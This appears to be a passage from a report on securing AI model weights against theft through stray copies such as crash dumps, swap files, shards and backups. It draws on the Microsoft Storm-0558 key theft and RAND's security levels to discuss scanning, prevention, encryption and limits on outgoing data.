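In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its explanation, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the protected environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft had also described moving the dump as standard practice, when it meant only that its rules did not forbid this at the time, though they do now. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material leave the protected environment and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

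The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break its encryption, and was still investigating them nine months later. According to the board, Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more likely than other explanations. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's "leading hypothesis", unless the key left the protected environment in some other form.

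Theft from a crash dump is therefore unconfirmed in this case, and nobody has shown that redaction and scanning failed in the way Microsoft first described. It is still true after the correction that Microsoft's rules had allowed dumps to leave the protected network and that its investigation found limitations in its credential scanning.

The case also shows how long a search can take. Microsoft decided to scan its whole network for the stolen key, and told the board that the scan was still unfinished even though it knew exactly which bytes to look for and had a strong reason to find them. The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

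A 1 TB model is hundreds of millions of times larger than a signing key, which takes up a few kilobytes. Weights are therefore much harder to move unnoticed, and a single dump may hold only part of them. But a stolen key is easier to deal with. Microsoft disabled the stolen key in June 2023, and every later attempt to use it helped investigators identify the hackers' activity. A developer can't disable a stolen copy of a model or learn about the thieves' activity from attempts to use it.

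### What security frameworks require

RAND lists taking forgotten copies among 38 ways to steal model weights. These include checkpoints and other files left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. Its real-world examples involve other kinds of data, such as Uber's backups of user databases in a less secure environment and a stolen laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members. In another example, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of data in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys.

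RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL2 upwards, it sets requirements for copies of weights:

| Level | Main requirements for copies |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Keep weights on servers, not laptops. Either prevent unapproved copies or search the network for them regularly. |
| SL3 | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places. Several people must approve each full copy. |
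| SL4 | Keep weights in physically separate facilities or machines, with hardware limits on how much data can leave. |
| SL5 | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, or in special devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights. |

At SL2, RAND also says that weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A core dump that contains weights is such a file, so a strict reading of the rule would cover it. But RAND's detailed measures don't mention crash dumps or swap, so a security team working through them might check only the places where people put weights deliberately. The approval rule at SL3 has a similar gap, because a GPU driver writes a dump without anyone's approval.

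A later list of controls from RAND includes 19 for model weights. One is a central inventory of production models, with rules on who may access them. Another is to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The inventory would help an organisation decide what to search for, but it would list models rather than every copy of them. It might also omit a checkpoint from an abandoned training run, which never became a production model. RAND's list also includes regular backups, which add to the copies an organisation has to track. It doesn't mention dumps, swap or leftover memory.

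The same list recommends hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to check that weights are intact. Comparing hashes can also find exact duplicates of a file, but not the same weights inside a larger dump, because any difference between two files produces a different hash.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far AI companies meet these requirements. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences. Many of the experts it interviewed believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels, but RAND did not inspect any company to check. The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed that a US agency check each year which recommended practices cloud providers follow, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. An AI company could answer similar questions about stray copies without helping attackers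 much, such as whether GPU dumps are off by default and how many unapproved copies it found in its last search.

### Can weights be centralized?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to techniques and design know-how. It contrasts this know-how, which is in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, with weights, which it says "can be centralized and secured" because they are a digital object that a company can keep on a few protected servers.

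This is true of the master files but much less true of weights in use. In the earlier checkpointing example, a training job on 128 machines had 2,048 partial copies of its state between saves, not counting dumps or swap. A model served from rented machines in several data centres is spread even more widely. In this respect, working copies of weights are more like know-how than the contrast suggests.

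A company can still centralize stray copies by protecting a larger area. At SL4, RAND allows this area to be a whole data centre, with controls on everything that crosses its boundary. A forgotten dump inside is in a central, protected place, and the company can keep it from leaving without finding it. This works best for a company with its own buildings. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirement, though a more specialized service might.

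The boundary also has to include the systems engineers use for debugging. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A crash dump can contain both. If engineers handle it as debugging material on the less protected systems, the weights in it get level 2 protection.

### Why scanning misses copies

Complete weight files are the easiest copies to find, because a scanner can search for the header that lists their arrays. Most other incidental copies lack this header. A core dump's header describes a program's memory, not a model. Swap holds scattered pages of memory instead of ordinary files. A deleted checkpoint may have lost its header while most of its weights remain.

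When a copy has no header, a scanner has to identify the weights from their values. Most weights are close to zero, which gives weights stored at 16 bits a statistical pattern that distinguishes them from text or photographs, but not clearly from gradients, optimizer averages or another project's data, all of which are common on an AI cluster. Weights stored at 4 bits have less of a pattern and can look much like compressed data.

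Compression and encryption can also hide copies from a scanner. Linux's usual crash handler compresses core dumps by default, so a scanner that doesn't unpack them will miss any weights inside. Encrypted copies look random to a scanner without the key. For example, a backup system may encrypt a staging folder and store the key elsewhere, so the scanner can't recognize the copy but whoever runs the backups can still read it.

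Shards are easy to overlook because they are small. A rule that flags files over 100 GB would catch a full GPU dump from the served trillion-parameter model, which holds 125 GB of weights per GPU, but would miss every dump from the fully sharded training job, where each GPU holds about 18 GB of the training state.

Knowing the weights gives a model's owner a big advantage. The owner can take a short sequence from each array and search for exact matches. Even 16 consecutive weights would rarely match unrelated data by chance. This should work well for a served model, but during training, a sequence from one checkpoint probably won't match a dump from an hour later. The search can also miss copies because converting weights from 16 to 8 bits changes the bytes, and some software rearranges arrays when it loads them onto the GPU.

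Drives can be scanned quickly enough that speed is not the main obstacle. Reading an 8 TB drive takes about 11 minutes at 12 GB per second. A scanner limited to 5% of that speed, to avoid disturbing other jobs, would take just under four hours. Unpacking and matching the data would take more time, but machines can do the work in parallel.

Stray copies are hard to find partly because searchers may not have access to the hardware that holds them. By the time a scan starts, the cloud provider may have given a rented machine to another customer, and a failed drive may be on its way back to the manufacturer. Containers may have left files on a host machine where the customer can't read them. Even a searcher with full access to a machine can't use ordinary software to read old data in a solid-state drive's spare blocks.

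### How many copies would a search miss?

Suppose a company has 4,000 machines and searches ten locations on each, such as the dump folder, swap, download caches and job folders. Suppose also that 2% of these locations contain a stray copy, that the search reaches 95% of them, and that it detects 90% of the copies it reaches. These figures are invented, because no published survey gives real ones. The expected number of missed copies is:

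**missed copies = machines × locations per machine × share with a copy × (1 − share searched × detection rate)**

There are 40,000 locations and 800 copies. The search finds 684 of them and misses 116. Changing one or two assumptions gives:

| Share with a copy | Share searched | Detection rate | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 90% | 116 |
| 2% | 95% | 99% | 48 |
| 2% | 100% | 99% | 8 |
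| 0.2% | 95% | 90% | 12 |

Better detection soon stops helping because it can't find copies in places the search never reaches. At a 99% detection rate, 40 of the 48 missed copies are in such places. Creating 90% fewer copies helps more than improving the scanner.

Finding every copy is much harder than finding most of them. If the scanner misses copies independently, it needs a better than 99.99% chance of finding each of the 800 to have a 95% chance of missing none. Misses tend to come in groups, though. A scanner that can't open compressed dumps will miss all of them, and a disk image with a model in its cache puts the same copy on every machine that uses it. The actual number of missed copies could therefore be far above or below the average.

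The scanner would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean locations it searched, staff would have about 370 false alarms to check as well as the 684 real copies. Later searches would find fewer real copies but about as many false alarms, and staff might start to ignore the scanner's alerts.

The number of missed copies is a poor measure of how much of the model is exposed. If all 116 were different shards from the 1,024-GPU training job, they would cover about 11% of the model, but if they were download caches, each could contain the whole model.

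A company can estimate how many stray copies exist by running two different searches and comparing the results. Suppose one finds 100 copies, the other finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40 of the first one's 100, which suggests that it detects about 40% of all copies, so its 80 finds imply a total of about 200. The two searches together found 140, so about 60 would remain unfound. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same copies. Two scanners that both ignore swap, for example, could find exactly the same copies and still miss every copy there.

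### Searching for copies

The case for searching is still strong despite these limits. A search can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated, such as a script that copies checkpoints to a forgotten folder. It also shows whether other controls work. For example, a company that finds new GPU dumps after turning them off knows that some machines have the wrong settings.

A company can measure its detection rate by planting test copies. Engineers could load a test model with known marker values, crash it deliberately and see which folders, backups and log collectors the markers reach. Then they could check whether the company's scanner finds them. RAND recommends a related test at SL4, in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer outside it.

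The scanner is a security risk because it needs to read every drive, and perhaps memory, on every machine that has handled weights. An intruder who took control of it could use it to find and collect the copies it was meant to remove. The company can reduce this risk by having the scanner report only the locations of copies and by giving it no permission to copy files elsewhere.

RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it. These might reveal an intruder who was looking for stray copies, but they would not find the copies themselves. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots don't work.

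### Preventing copies

Preventing stray copies reduces the need to search for them. An operator can turn off core dumps and GPU dumps, disable swap, and use diskless machines, which boot over the network and have no local drives. Cutting the power to a diskless machine erases almost everything it held. Prevention also works for weights that a scanner would not recognize.

Some copies would remain. A diskless machine can still write a dump to a network folder, where more people may be able to read it. Data can stay in host or GPU memory until something clears it or the power goes off. Settings can change when staff repair a machine or install new software, so checking them at the start of every job is safer than checking once a year.

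The main objection is that engineers use dumps to find bugs. At $88 per machine-hour, the price in Google's checkpointing example, a cluster of 4,000 machines costs $352,000 an hour. If the lack of a dump kept the whole cluster idle for three extra hours, it would cost just over $1 million. Usually the loss would be much smaller, because the job can restart from a checkpoint while engineers investigate. The expensive faults are those that return after every restart, such as the numerical problems in the fault-tolerance study, which engineers took up to several days to trace.

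RAND acknowledges this conflict. Its SL3 rules let staff use weights only through restricted software or in an isolated room. Popular debugging and interpretability tools don't comply, because they give their users full access to the weights. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a fault that has stopped the service. RAND found that experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity at the two highest levels.

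Engineers can avoid much of the burden by debugging without the real weights. The GPU dump flags described earlier leave out memory but still show where the program failed. For many crashes, engineers could also run a model with the same architecture and random weights, because an illegal memory access usually depends on the sizes of the arrays, not the numbers in them. Numerical faults may appear only with the real weights, so engineers could debug those inside the protected area and delete the files before the machine returns to normal use.

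### Making copies useless or hard to move

The remaining option is to limit what a thief can do with the copies that escape notice. The board recommended this for signing keys. If a provider replaces its keys automatically, perhaps every month, a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it delayed the removal and stopped replacing such keys that year after manual replacement caused a major outage. As a result, the stolen key, which dated from 2016, still worked in 2023.

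A machine could encrypt its dumps and staged files with a key from a central service, which would delete the key after a week. This scheduled cryptographic erase would make every copy of those files unreadable, including copies in backups and on returned drives, even if nobody knew they existed.

Encryption doesn't protect a copy while someone is using it. An engineer has to decrypt a dump to examine it and may save the decrypted version. A thief who takes the files and the key during the first week can keep both. The central service must also delete keys reliably, but Microsoft's experience suggests a company may suspend such a process if it causes an outage.

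Stronger designs keep readable weights away from most software. At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing in which the decryption key never leaves protected hardware and only approved code can run there. For SL5, it proposes devices that hold the weights themselves and can't output them. An ordinary crash dump from the surrounding machine should then contain no readable weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the 2024 levels for weights. They advised organisations that may need level 4 or 5 protection for know-how to start planning slow items now, such as buildings and supplier checks.

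Limits on outgoing data rely on weights being large. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests hardware that lets out no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so sending out one 125 GB GPU dump would take two and a half years. The limit applies to every copy inside the boundary, including copies nobody knows about. It would not have stopped the theft of Microsoft's signing key, which is small enough to pass through almost any limit.

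The details of an output limit matter a lot. In an example for SL3, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight is 500 GB, so an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it out in ten months. RAND warns that 4-bit versions work fairly well and that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

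Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The limits cover only data sent over a network. A drive carried out of the building can hold several complete models, so operators need equally strict rules for repairs, returns and disposal.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed theft of weights by any method, including theft from incidental copies, as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks involved copies the developers had deliberately given out.

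There are no reports of a stray copy being stolen, but such a theft would be unusually easy to miss. The victim might not know the copy existed. It would probably have no logs of anyone reading the copy, and the original weights would still be in place. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Even in the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft did not discover the theft on its own. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert. The hackers had to use the key on Microsoft's service, where a customer could see the access. Someone who had copied a model from an old dump could run it without contacting the developer or any of its customers.
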